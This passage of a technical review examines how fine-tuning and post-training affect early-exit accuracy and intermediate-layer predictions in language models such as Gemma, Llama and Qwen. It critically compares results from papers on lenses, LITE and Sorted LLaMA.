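After fine-tuning, exits on the two-class data moved earlier or stayed at the same layer, except that Gemma's moved one layer later with an allowance of 4 points. On the other data, most exits moved later. The later exits may only reflect a higher accuracy requirement, because the accuracy an exit has to reach depends on the best accuracy in the same arm. Fine-tuning raised that best accuracy by 1 or 2 points with two classes, 3 or 4 with three, and 4 to 8 with five. On the three-class data, frozen Gemma could exit at 0.72, while fine-tuned Gemma had to reach 0.76, which the frozen model didn't reach at any layer.

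A fairer comparison sets the frozen model's exit with an allowance of 2 points against the fine-tuned model's exit with an allowance of 4, because the accuracies they require are then much closer:

| Classes | Model | Accuracy required | Exit layer | Speed-up by layer and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.92 → 0.92 | 14 → 12 | 4.2 → 4.2 |
| Two | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 → 0.93 | 9 → 7 | 5.8 → 6.9 |
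| Two | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 → 0.92 | 9 → 7 | 5.3 → 5.8 |
| Two | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 → 0.92 | 12 → 9 | 3.1 → 4.5 |
| Three | Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.72 → 0.74 | 14 → 15 | 4.6 → 2.3 |
| Three | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 → 0.76 | 11 → 10 | 3.3 → 3.2 |
| Three | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.75 | 10 → 10 | not reached → 2.9 |
| Three | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.75 | 13 → 13 | 3.7 → 2.5 |
| Five | Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.53 → 0.59 | 15 → 14 | 2.5 → 1.9 |
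| Five | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 → 0.61 | 10 → 12 | not reached → 2.1 |
| Five | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 10 → 10 | not reached → 2.1 |
| Five | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 → 0.60 | 14 → 14 | 2.1 → 1.8 |

The exit layer came earlier in six cases, stayed the same in four and moved later in two, even though the fine-tuned model had to reach a higher accuracy in eight of the twelve. On three classes, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.76 at layer 10, where the frozen model was still below 0.75. Fine-tuning also produced a clear gain within the first third of a model's layers. On two classes, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.94 at layer 8, the ninth of 28, where the frozen model was still below 0.92.

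When the classifiers had whole reviews, fine-tuning seems to have left predictions near the exit layers at least as good as before. Results at the exit layers don't show what happened in earlier layers, including for Gemma on three classes. At layer 12, frozen Gemma's accuracy was at least 0.70 and fine-tuned Gemma's was below 0.74, so fine-tuning could have raised or lowered it.

The speed-ups by layer and sentence depend more on the early layers, and they differ between models. On the three-class data, Gemma's speed-up halved with fine-tuning while its accuracy rose by 2 points, and Qwen's fell by a third while its accuracy rose by 1 point. The Llama models lost almost none of their speed-up or gained some. Frozen Llama-3.2-3B never came within 2 points of its best accuracy with this method, whereas the fine-tuned version reached a higher accuracy at a speed-up of 2.9. A decline in the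 early predictions of Gemma and perhaps Qwen would fit this pattern, but the evidence is weak because frozen Gemma's best accuracy at any layer was 0.74, and its speed-up would also have shrunk as it approached that accuracy.

Hůla and colleagues write that fine-tuning reduced the advantage of their method, exit by layer and sentence, over exit by layer alone for all models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. On the five-class data with an allowance of 4 points, fine-tuning raised their method's speed-up from 1.6 to 2.1 in both Llama models and lowered the speed-up of exit by layer. They also searched about 250 threshold settings on the test reviews, so their method's speed-ups are probably somewhat optimistic both with and without fine-tuning.

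### Why early accuracy might have fallen in Gemma

Gemma-3n's unusual design makes it hard to generalise from. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) describes a model for phones and other small devices, with 8 billion parameters, of which only about 4 billion need to be in fast memory. Much of the rest is extra embeddings, with a separate set for each layer. The top layers all reuse the attention keys and values of a middle layer, which are the vectors that carry information from one token to later ones. Any information the top layers take from earlier tokens must therefore be present by that middle layer. Fine-tuning might therefore place unusual demands on the lower layers, but this is a guess.

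Depth is also hard to separate from the amount of text. In the plot that compares the two arms, the first point covers one sentence and three layers, and each later point adds one sentence and three layers. If a review opens with "I bought this in March", its sentiment can't be predicted from that sentence at any layer. The map of layers against sentences could separate the two effects, but the researchers describe the drop only as affecting earlier layers and sentences together.

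They find the drop surprising partly because they designed the loss to encourage correct answers from partial text, but it did this only weakly. In the fine-tuned arm, they averaged the representations of the sentences read so far at each point in the review, then averaged those averages. The classifier made a single prediction from the result, so the loss never scored a prediction based on the opening alone.

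The double averaging also gave the classifiers different inputs in the two arms. In a ten-sentence review, the fine-tuned arm gives the first sentence a weight of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or about 0.29, and the last a weight of 0.01. (This assumes the formula was meant to run from one to ten sentences, not from zero to nine as printed.) The frozen arm gives every sentence a weight of 0.10. To measure exit by layer, the researchers gave each classifier only the last sentence's average, which had contributed almost nothing to training in the fine-tuned arm. This mismatch could lower accuracy most in the early layers, where attention has had few layers in which to bring information from the rest of the review into the last sentence. It doesn't easily explain a drop on opening sentences, where the weighting favoured the fine-tuned arm.

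Changing only the classifier's input can move the best layer a long way. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed frozen Llama models for sentiment, including both of the Llama models discussed here. For Llama-3.2-3B on IMDB film reviews, the best layer was 13 (91.8 percent accuracy) when the classifier read the last token, and 4 (95.2 percent) when it read a weighted average over all tokens. A plain average at layer 14 also gave 95.2 percent, so the exact position of the best layer doesn't mean much when accuracy varies this little across layers.

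These probes also show that the early layers held sentiment information that fine-tuning could remove. In frozen Llama-3.1-8B, a logistic regression on the combined mean, maximum and minimum of layer 3's activations over tokens classified short film-review excerpts as positive or negative with 96 percent accuracy. On a harder dataset with six emotions, the best accuracy was 87 percent, at layer 0. So a lack of readable sentiment information in the early layers is not a good general explanation for poor predictions there, though it may still apply to telling a three-star review from a four-star one.

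The training settings differed between the arms as well:

| | Frozen arm | Fine-tuned arm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Reviews per step | 128 | 16 |
| Passes through the data | 20 | 2 |
| Training steps | about 1,600 | 1,250 |

The two arms trained for similar numbers of steps but at different learning rates. With the Adam-type optimisers used here, a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate per step, so over the whole run a classifier weight could move by about 0.016 in the frozen arm and 0.125 in the fine-tuned arm. If this left the frozen classifiers short of their best, the true early drop is larger than it appears in the plots, and part of the gain in the later layers comes from better-trained classifiers. The fine-tuned arm had disadvantages too, because its classifiers trained on each review only twice and on hidden states that kept changing.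 The small loss weight of 0.1 probably did little harm to the classifiers themselves, since each one gets gradients only from its own loss and the optimiser largely cancels out the scale of those gradients.

### The missing control

Refitting the classifiers would resolve much of this uncertainty. After fine-tuning, the researchers could freeze the model and replace the classifiers trained alongside it with new ones, trained on the new hidden states with the same inputs and settings as the frozen arm. As in the earlier split between loss and mismatch, any drop in accuracy from the frozen arm to the refitted classifiers would be due to lost information, and the rest of the original drop would come from training the classifiers differently.

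The control would take little time. Training one classifier took 2.7 minutes, so training all 35 for Gemma would take about an hour and a half, even one after another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 67 minutes.

Applying the classifiers trained on the frozen model, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's states would show how much accuracy they lose. Fine-tuning with the last layer's loss alone would show whether the intermediate losses had protected the early layers or disturbed them. Repeated runs would also help, because the researchers report a single accuracy for each configuration. With 5,000 test reviews and an accuracy near 0.75, the standard error from the choice of reviews alone is 0.6 percentage points, which is enough to shift an exit by a layer where accuracy changes little between layers.

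Laubrock tried part of this in his experiments on human and AI authorship, exchanging probes between base and post-trained models. He measured performance with d′, the distance between the two classes' scores in standard deviations. On the text's own tokens, the exchange lowered d′ by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged over the models. The largest single drop was 0.54, in the top layers of one model. Probes trained on the base models therefore kept working after post-training, including in the early layers, though the post-training was not specifically meant to teach the label they predicted.

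In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on Yelp reviews with a final-only loss, then froze the models and trained a new linear sentiment classifier at every layer. They compared models trained on clean data with models trained on corrupted data. Flipping 40 percent of the labels cut final accuracy from 94 to 85 percent in Llama-2 and from 94 to 58 percent in Qwen2, but the hidden states in the first layers stayed very similar to those of the cleanly trained model. Because the researchers didn't use the pretrained model as a baseline, these results don't show whether fine-tuning raised or lowered early accuracy.

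*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) covers the frozen half of the comparison separately. It reports that a lightweight readout trained on frozen Llama-3.2-3B classified sentiment much better than prompting the same model did. That readout combined information from many layers, so it doesn't provide a baseline for the early ones alone. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no replication of the drop in early-layer accuracy that Hůla and colleagues found, and no published reply to it.

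### Final accuracy against early exit

Hůla and colleagues interpret their result as "an unexplored tension" between training for final accuracy and preserving the "gradient structures" that make early exit effective. They use "gradient structures" to mean the way accuracy changes across layers and sentences, not the gradients used in training. They suggest looking for fine-tuning methods that preserve this pattern.

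Their account of the pattern is not quite consistent. They write that fine-tuning flattened the differences in accuracy across early layers and partial texts, but also that it lowered early accuracy and raised late accuracy, which would make the overall curve steeper. The flattening is easier to see in the upper layers. Accuracy in the frozen models usually peaked about halfway up and then fell slightly, and fine-tuning levelled out that decline.

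Related work suggests that such a conflict depends on how the loss constrains the intermediate layers. In *LEAP* (2026), losses at intermediate layers prevented early exit in small encoders distilled from larger models, that is, trained to imitate them. In encoders trained to match the larger model layer by layer, the hidden state almost never settled near its final value before the last layer. DistilBERT, trained to match only the larger model's output, could exit early on 71.5 percent of texts. However, the exit rule tested whether the hidden state had stopped changing, not whether an early prediction was correct.

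*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that training with an early loss improved early predictions. The researchers fine-tuned three models, including Mistral-7B, using LoRA and a loss that weighted an early prediction half as much as the final one. After 10,000 steps, early predictions agreed with the full model's 35 to 53 percent of the time. The gain may be small, since separately trained heads on Mistral-7B had already reached 30 to 49 percent at three depths. Agreement with the full model also doesn't measure accuracy. But the early loss made up a third of the total in this experiment, compared with 2.4 percent for each early layer in Gemma, which could be one reason the early predictions didn't get worse.

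## Released models: intermediate predictions before and after post-training

Developers often release both a pretrained base model and a post-trained version, which has also gone through instruction tuning and sometimes reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). The post-trained version tends to settle on its final prediction in later layers than the base model does. That makes early exit harder, but it doesn't mean that post-training made the early predictions worse. Most comparisons measure agreement with the final prediction, which post-training also changes, and the late layers seem to cause most of the delay.

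### A score for early exit

Wei and colleagues, who reported that newer models suit early exit less well, rate each model with a score. For an exit at layer l of L, it combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity between the logits at that layer and the final ones:

w_l = (L − l) / L

S_l = cos(z_l, z_L)

A_l = S̃_l^α · w_l^(1−α)

Here z_l holds the logits the model's own output head gives at layer l, S̃_l is S_l rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α balances the two parts. The model's score is the average of A_l over all layers except the last. The researchers used 100 prompts from each of four datasets: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA (hard science questions) and HumanEval (programming problems). They compared eight models in detail and reported scores for 19.

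They also estimated the most layers each model could skip. For every token, they compared each layer's logits with the final logits, which a real system would not have yet, and exited at the first layer where the cosine similarity passed a threshold. They set the threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most 5 percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Score | MMLU accuracy, full → exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → exit | Layers skipped |
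|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 41 → 38% | 4.69% | 21 → 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 54 → 52% | 0.18% | 37 → 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 76 → 73% | 0.32% | 85 → 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24 → 24% | 0% | 53 → 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41 → 39% | 0.10% | 54 → 51% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 74 → 69% | 7.26% | 61 → 57% | 4.48% |

Even 4.69 percent of Llama2-7B's 32 layers is only 1.5 layers per token. A high score doesn't always mean a high skip rate, since Qwen3-8B scored almost as high as Llama2-7B but could skip almost no layers on MMLU. Qwen2-7B running all its layers answered 24 percent of the four-choice MMLU questions correctly, no better than guessing, so its result there is weak evidence about early exit.

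The score is also hard to interpret because it covers a narrow range. The paper doesn't give α, but with α = 0.5, 32 layers and the usual rescaling, (S_l + 1)/2, a model whose every layer matched the last perfectly would score 0.67. A model whose intermediate logits were unrelated to the final ones would still score 0.47, slightly more than Llama3-8B scored.

Two sets of logits can give identical predictions and still have a negative cosine similarity. Logits of (3, 1) and (0, −2) give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, yet their cosine is −0.32. In Qwen2-7B, logit similarity stayed low or negative through most of the layers, while the ten most probable tokens came to overlap with the ten most probable in the final output. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the last layers strongly recalibrate the probabilities, but a shift shared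 by all the logits could produce the same pattern.

The decline across generations is uneven, and the scores look more like differences between model families than a trend over time. Llama's score fell from 0.52 to 0.46 and then stayed about level, but Qwen's rose from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 over three generations. GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, had the highest score of all 19 models. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and its developers trained it for reasoning. Wei and colleagues associate both traits with less potential for early exit.

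### Later agreement after instruction tuning

The same researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. The tuned version's intermediate logits came to resemble its final logits at later layers than the base version's did, and the researchers conclude that post-training makes early exit harder. This may well be right for anyone who wants to reproduce the tuned model's output, but the evidence is one pair of models, with results shown only as curves. A change to the last layer alone could also produce the same curves, so the comparison can't show whether the intermediate predictions got worse or only the final ones changed.

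They also followed Pythia-12B through pretraining. At first, similarity to the final logits rose steadily with depth. By the end, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose only near the top. Layers that have learned little may add little to the running sum, so early in pretraining the intermediate and final predictions can agree even when both are useless.

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, provides much broader evidence, from six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and another test of Qwen 3 4B. The measure is

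KL(p_l ‖ p_L)

where p_l is the prediction read at layer l and p_L the same model's final prediction. The tuned models stayed further from their own final predictions through much of the stack.

This measure depends on how confident the final prediction is. Suppose the prediction at layer l gives some token a probability of 0.5. If the final prediction gives that token 0.1, the token contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the final prediction gives it 0.001, the token contributes 3.1 nats. Tuning could therefore widen the gap just by making the final predictions more confident.

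To rule this out, Zhou compared tokens for which the two versions' final predictions were about equally confident. In the late layers, the tuned models' gap was still larger, by 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens. The tuned models' top choice also changed about 0.2 more times over the remaining layers, a measure that doesn't involve the final probabilities.

The size of the delay depends a good deal on the text. In a further test, both versions read the same continuation, which either the tuned model or the base model had written. The tuned model read it with or without its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The figures show how much larger the tuned model's late gap was than the base model's, in nats:

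| Who wrote the text | Chat template | All tokens | Tokens with equally confident final predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | yes | +1.18 | +0.55 |
| Tuned model | no | +0.55 | +0.20 |
| Base model | yes | +0.61 | +0.03 |
| Base model | no | +0.43 | +0.01 |

On text written by the base model, the difference nearly disappears once the final predictions are matched for confidence. Zhou gives this result little weight because the matching was less exact on this text, and the uncertainty is about ±0.2 nats. Still, it suggests that the delay occurs mainly on text in the tuned model's own style and format, and may be small on other text.

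A similar delay appears after reinforcement learning. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, tracked the entropy of logit-lens predictions in mathematics models. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats, equivalent to an even choice among 12 tokens, by layer 10 of 28. In the post-trained version, it stayed above 5 nats, equivalent to about 150 tokens, until between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern. Because the comparison is between the base and final models, it also includes the effect of any supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning.

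A low-entropy prediction in an early layer can be wrong. The base model may be confident in the wrong token, such as the input token, which the logit lens often picks on BLOOM. Meng and colleagues also found that when the base Qwen model answered the same competition problems several times, the answers that settled later were more often correct. Accuracy rose from 17 percent in the group that settled earliest to 41 percent in the group that settled latest. How late an individual answer settled only weakly predicted whether it was correct, with an AUC of about 0.6, but these results give no reason to treat late settling as damage.

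Rewarding early exits during reinforcement learning can also make a model exit earlier. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) added exits to Qwen3-4B, trained them to match the final output, and then rewarded the model for exiting early. The average share of layers used fell from 98 to about 95 percent, while accuracy rose from 47 percent to between 55 and 60 percent.

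### Which layers cause the delay

Zhou exchanged parts of the base and tuned versions to find out where the delay comes from. The experiment moved the feed-forward networks, the small networks that follow attention, in about 40 percent of the layers at a time from one version to the other, and measured the change in the gap over the last fifth of the layers. The figures are averages over five pairs, in nats:

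| Exchange | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned networks put into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base networks put into the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Random changes of matching size in the late layers moved the gap by only 0.003 nats, so disturbing layers near the output does not by itself explain the effect. The exchange supports the idea that tuning delays agreement mainly by changing the late layers, and that the early layers contribute little.

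In a repeat of the experiment, putting the tuned model's late networks into the base model widened the gap by only 0.07 nats, with an interval that includes zero, so that half of the result is weaker. The reverse exchange still narrowed the gap by 0.63 nats. The experiment also didn't exchange the attention weights and covered only the last fifth of the layers, so it doesn't show what a readout at layer 5 would produce.

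In Gemma 3 4B, the late networks mattered most for style. In blind comparisons, the intact tuned model was preferred to the one with late base networks on 95 percent of prompts that tested an assistant's manner. Accuracy went from 52 to 48 percent on 60 exam questions and from 85 to 93 percent on 40 reasoning problems, but both changes could be due to chance. An intermediate prediction that lacks the tuned style could therefore differ from the final one and still have the right content.

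Tuning can also change earlier layers in ways that matter for the final output, even if those changes barely affect the layer at which the prediction settles. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) fed the hidden states of a base model into the late layers of its fine-tuned descendant, and vice versa. Several instruction-tuned descendants depended heavily on their own earlier layers, whereas models further pretrained on code or biomedical text hardly did.

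For mathematics, at least, post-training does not seem to change which layers matter most. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports the effect of disabling individual layers in Qwen and Llama models. The Qwen models could not produce coherent text without layer 1, and the Llama models could not do so without the first two layers. Disabling layer 23 in the Qwen models sharply reduced accuracy, and disabling layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models also reduced it. The same layers remained critical in the instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learned versions. A shift of the main calculations to deeper layers is therefore unlikely to explain why predictions settle later after post-training.

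### Early matches in Llama 2 chat models

Post-trained models can still reach their final choice well before the last layer. Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, applied the ordinary output head to every layer of two Llama 2 chat models, with no special training for early exit. For each token they recorded the first layer whose top choice was the same as the final one:

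| Task | 7B: average layer (of 32) | 7B: tokens matched early | 13B: average layer (of 40) | 13B: tokens matched early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 23.5 | 88% | 25.5 | 92% |
| Summaries | 21.1 | 95% | 24.3 | 64% |
| Questions about stories | 20.7 | 97% | 23.5 | 72% |

On translation, an ideal system could therefore skip about a quarter of the smaller model's layers and a third of the larger one's. On GSM8K, the average matching layer in the 7B model was 20.6 of 32, yet Wei and colleagues could skip only 2 percent of Llama2-7B's layers there. The model versions may differ, but the exit rules differ far more. Wei and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.80 between the full sets of logits, and the top choice can be right many layers before the cosine reaches that threshold. Their skip rates are therefore not an upper limit on early exit.

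The rule that Shan and colleagues used errs in the other direction, because it counts chance matches. RoBERTa, fine-tuned to detect paraphrases, first matched its final answer at layer 1.3 of 12 on average. But with only two possible answers, random guessing at each layer would produce the first match at layer 2 on average. Chance matches are much rarer when the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so they affect the Llama figures less.

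A usable early exit has to rely on a sign such as high confidence, low entropy or a top choice that stays the same over several layers, because the final answer isn't available yet. With these signs, the Llama models gained only a little speed and exited far from the ideal layer.

Skipping layers also causes problems for later tokens, because their attention needs the earlier tokens' keys and values at every layer, and the skipped layers never computed them. Shan and colleagues copied the last computed state into the skipped layers. Short sentences came out well, but errors built up in longer ones, and one translation by the 7B model ended in stray fragments of words. A prediction at layer 20 that matches the final prediction when all earlier tokens have used the full model may not match it when some of them have skipped layers.

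There was no base model in these tests, so they don't show whether chat training moved the matching layer.

### Better readouts

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDecode*, a different team from the one behind the early-exit score, found that much of the low confidence in middle layers comes from the readout. They froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a small readout at each of layers 8, 16 and 24 of 32:

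p_l = softmax(W T_l h_l)

W is the model's own output matrix and T_l is a new square matrix, so this readout is close to a tuned lens without the offset. It has the same training target as the tuned lens. From the same hidden states at these layers, the original head gave mostly low probabilities to the tokens the model went on to produce, while the new readouts gave many of those tokens high probabilities.

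Their system uses these readouts to start on the next token early. It later runs the skipped layers for several tokens in parallel, which supplies the missing keys and values, and then checks the early tokens against the final predictions. The results on programming problems were:

| Readout at the intermediate layers | Speed relative to normal | Outputs identical to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Original head | 0.84× | 99.5% |
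| Trained readouts | 1.51× | 99.6% |
| Trained on several kinds of task | 1.29× | 99.8% |
| Trained readouts, no check | 1.64× | 65.2% |

With the original head, the system was slower than normal decoding, so mismatch alone removed the benefit of early predictions. The last row shows that the trained readouts still make errors. With a strict confidence threshold, the check rejected only about 6 percent of early tokens, but a program has many tokens, and one wrong token can change everything after it.

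The readouts worked best on the kind of task they were trained on, so some of their success may come from learning what code usually looks like. The small matrix, T_l, can only recombine directions that W already uses, so it can't imitate every full-sized head, contrary to what Wei, Chen and colleagues argue. In their test, however, full-sized heads gave no extra speed (1.49×).

*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different readout, which relies on the model's own upper layers. At layer l, it keeps only the hidden states of the prompt's first and last tokens and passes them through the remaining layers. The answer should come right after the last token. In this kind of model, the first token's state can't depend on later tokens, so it contains nothing about the question. When SimLens gets an answer right, the information it used about the question must therefore already have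 been in the last token's state at layer l.

The researchers had first adapted all their models to question answering with LoRA. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the answer could be read much earlier with a linear probe than with the logit lens. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, SimLens rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model by layer 18, while the logit lens only began to improve at layer 21. SimLens stayed at chance, about 24 percent, up to layer 12, so the early layers probably don't contain the answer yet at the last token, even in a form that the upper layers could use.

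The logit lens can seem far less accurate than it is when its prediction can be any token in the vocabulary. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 0 percent at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, where SimLens scored 84.9 percent. The lens never gave the correct word, though guessing between "yes" and "no" would have scored much higher.

In newer models, with the choice limited to the possible answers, SimLens at its best layer was between 1.1 points less accurate and 0.7 points more accurate than the logit lens at its best layer. Its advantage was in the middle layers. For example, it was 39.6 points more accurate on ARC at layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But SimLens uses the upper layers for further computation, so it shows only that the model could finish the answer from the intermediate state, not that a simple readout could find the answer there.

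The experiment also includes the base model LLaMA-7B and its chat-tuned descendant, Vicuna-7B. The best SimLens layer was later in Vicuna on all three datasets (layer 26 versus 24 in LLaMA, 21 versus 16, and 20 versus 19). This fits the other evidence of a delay but adds little to it, because both models had also gone through LoRA training, and LLaMA's accuracy on ARC hardly changed between layers 20 and 24.

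### Reusing a lens after fine-tuning

Trained readouts recover many predictions from post-trained models, but pretrained models such as BLOOM need them too. One can measure how much mismatch fine-tuning adds by fitting a readout to the base model and applying it to the fine-tuned one.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether a tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B still works on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of it. They combined the LLaMA lens's translations with Vicuna's own output head and compared the result with a lens fitted to Vicuna. On RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, the LLaMA lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final predictions than the Vicuna lens's. On a dataset of conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The LLaMA lens also did much better than the logit lens. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning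 has a minimal effect on the representations the lens uses.

That conclusion is a little too strong for the RedPajama text. A token covers roughly four bytes of English, so 0.3 bits per byte is about 1.2 bits per token, or 0.8 nats. That is about as large as the delay Zhou found with tuned lenses, although the 0.3 figure is for the worst layer. The conversations are closer to how people use Vicuna, but both lenses were trained on RedPajama, and a lens fitted to Vicuna on conversations might have done better than either.

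Even so, the old translations remained usable, which suggests that chat training did not thoroughly reorganise the intermediate states. Tsatsos found that probes separating harmful from harmless requests also remained usable. Neither test shows whether the intermediate predictions became more or less accurate. The lens test checks how well the old and new readouts match Vicuna's final output, and neither comparison includes the accuracy of LLaMA's own intermediate predictions on the same questions.

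## Instruction tuning with and without losses at intermediate layers

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of applying a loss only at the final layer, because the models differ in too many other ways. In 2024, two research teams instead fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on the same instructions with and without losses at intermediate layers. Text generated from the middle layers was mostly gibberish when the loss was applied only at the final layer, but adding intermediate losses made it readable from about halfway through the model. Text from the final layer was about equally good either way. Neither team generated text from the pretrained model at the same depths, so the results don't show that fine-tuning made intermediate predictions worse.

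### LITE

Varshney, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Acceleration of LLaMA Inference by Enabling Intermediate Layer Decoding*, fine-tuned the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. Their method, LITE (losses from intermediate layers), applies the model's own output head at several layers, computes the usual next-token loss at each, and takes a weighted average:

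ℒ = (w_1 ℒ_1 + w_2 ℒ_2 + … + w_L ℒ_L) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_L)

Setting every loss weight except w_L to zero gives standard tuning. In the 32-layer model, every fourth layer from layer 8 to the last had a loss weight of 1 and the others had 0, so the final layer had one seventh of the total weight. In the 40-layer model, it had one ninth. The researchers left out the layers below 8 because they expected them to predict poorly. They trained all the model's parameters rather than LoRA adapters.

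To test a layer, they generated whole answers from it, skipping the layers above. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then scored these answers against the final layer's on 730 instructions from four test sets, seeing each pair in both orders. In the standard model, answers from the intermediate layers were considerably worse, and quality fell further at lower layers. The paper shows these scores only in a plot, but it prints some of the answers. For a question about plant and animal protein, layer 28 of the standard model produced recognisable sentences with broken words such as "amino achren". Layer 24's output soon became little more than the word "quantity" repeated, and layer 20 produced unrelated pieces of words. With LITE, all three layers produced fluent answers.

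In a second test, the researchers gave every layer the same preceding text, generated by the final layer, and counted how often each layer's top token matched the final layer's. Agreement rose with depth in both models, but with LITE it was much higher at the intermediate layers, with peaks at the layers that had their own loss.

The peaks suggest that part of the gain comes from a better fit between those layers and the head. Layer 13 adds an update to the state from layer 12, so its output probably holds at least as much information about the next token, yet the head predicts the token less well from it. Refitting the readout at each layer would show how much of the gain comes from this better fit, but the experiment didn't include that step.

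Even a small weight seems to help an early layer. In a variant, the weights rose from 1 at layer 8 to 7 at layer 32, which cut layer 8's share of the loss from 14 to less than 4 percent, but agreement in the lower layers fell only slightly. In the sentiment experiment by Hůla and colleagues, each of Gemma's early layers had 2.4 percent of the loss, so this small share may explain less of the early drop than it seems to. The comparison is loose, though, because that experiment used LoRA and separate classifiers.

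Final-layer answers were about as good with LITE as without it on all four test sets. However, Varshney and colleagues trained the LITE model for five epochs (passes through the data) to bring its training loss close to that of standard tuning. LITE can therefore match standard tuning when it trains long enough, which may be longer than standard tuning needs.

### How much early exit saved

The researchers then used early exit at the layers trained with LITE. The confidence thresholds fell from 0.95 at layers 8 and 12 to 0.7 at layer 28. They chose these thresholds, apparently on the test questions, so that more than 95 percent of the tokens emitted at each layer would match the final layer's prediction. Early exit reduced computation by 37.86 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 46.35 percent in the larger one.

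They also compared several exit rules on the smaller model, using the 80 questions of one test set:

| Rule | Quality (out of 10) | Computation (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all layers | 7.78 | 184 |
| Exit when confident | 7.72 | 123 |
| Exit at random, often | 5.93 | 69 |
| Exit at random, less often | 6.91 | 129 |
| Take the exits in rotation | 6.97 | 124 |

Random exit and rotation can use about as much compute as exit by confidence, but they lose about 0.8 points, compared with 0.06 for exit by confidence. So even after LITE, the intermediate layers are often wrong, and saving compute with little loss depends on using confidence to identify where they are right. In the standard model, confidence was a poor guide to agreement with the final layer, and early exit produced text such as "med meditation med meditation".

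Three graduate students also scored the answers and gave similar averages, 7.51 for the full model and 7.43 with early exit. But in one printed answer comparing two programming languages, early exit introduced an error, saying that JavaScript has static data types.

The savings are also relative to a slow way of generating text. Systems normally store each token's attention keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Varshney and colleagues switched this storage off because an early exit leaves the upper layers' entries missing. Shan and colleagues filled such gaps by copying states upward. They also fine-tuned a LLaMA model with intermediate losses, and with copied states it performed worse than the model without those losses. Intermediate losses may therefore improve a layer's own prediction but make its state a worse substitute for the states above.

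### Sorted fine-tuning and the new heads

Kavehzadeh, Valipour and colleagues (2024), in *Sorted LLaMA*, ran a similar comparison on the 13-billion-parameter model, also with Alpaca. Sorted fine-tuning averages the losses at eight layers, every fourth layer from 12 to 40, all computed with the same output head. The sorted and standard models both trained for two epochs.

Their most important control experiment tests for readout mismatch. After standard tuning, they froze the layers and trained a separate output head at each intermediate depth for one more epoch, which added over a billion parameters in total. If the middle layers already held the information needed for good answers, and the original head simply could not decode it, the new heads should have closed most of the gap to the sorted model.

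PandaLM, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to compare answers, judged the results on 170 instructions. The score is

(wins − losses) / number of comparisons

so it is 1 if the sorted model always wins and −1 if it always loses. (The printed formula divides by the number of ties, but the reported scores match the counts only with this version.) At equal depths, the sorted model scored as follows:

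| Layer (of 40) | Against standard tuning, original head | Against standard tuning, new heads |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.165 | −0.118 |
| 16 | 0.194 | 0.329 |
| 20 | 0.712 | 0.703 |
| 24 | 0.829 | 0.797 |
| 28 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| 32 | 0.806 | 0.756 |
| 36 | 0.409 | 0.271 |
| 40 | −0.059 | −0.059 |

At layer 20, the new heads barely reduced the sorted model's lead. They helped most at layer 36, close to the layer for which the original head was trained. *EE-Tuning*, another 2024 project that trains added exits on existing models, likewise found that deep exits worked best and describes them as performing reasonably well. The two full models were nearly level, as the score of −0.059 on 170 instructions is within one standard error of zero.

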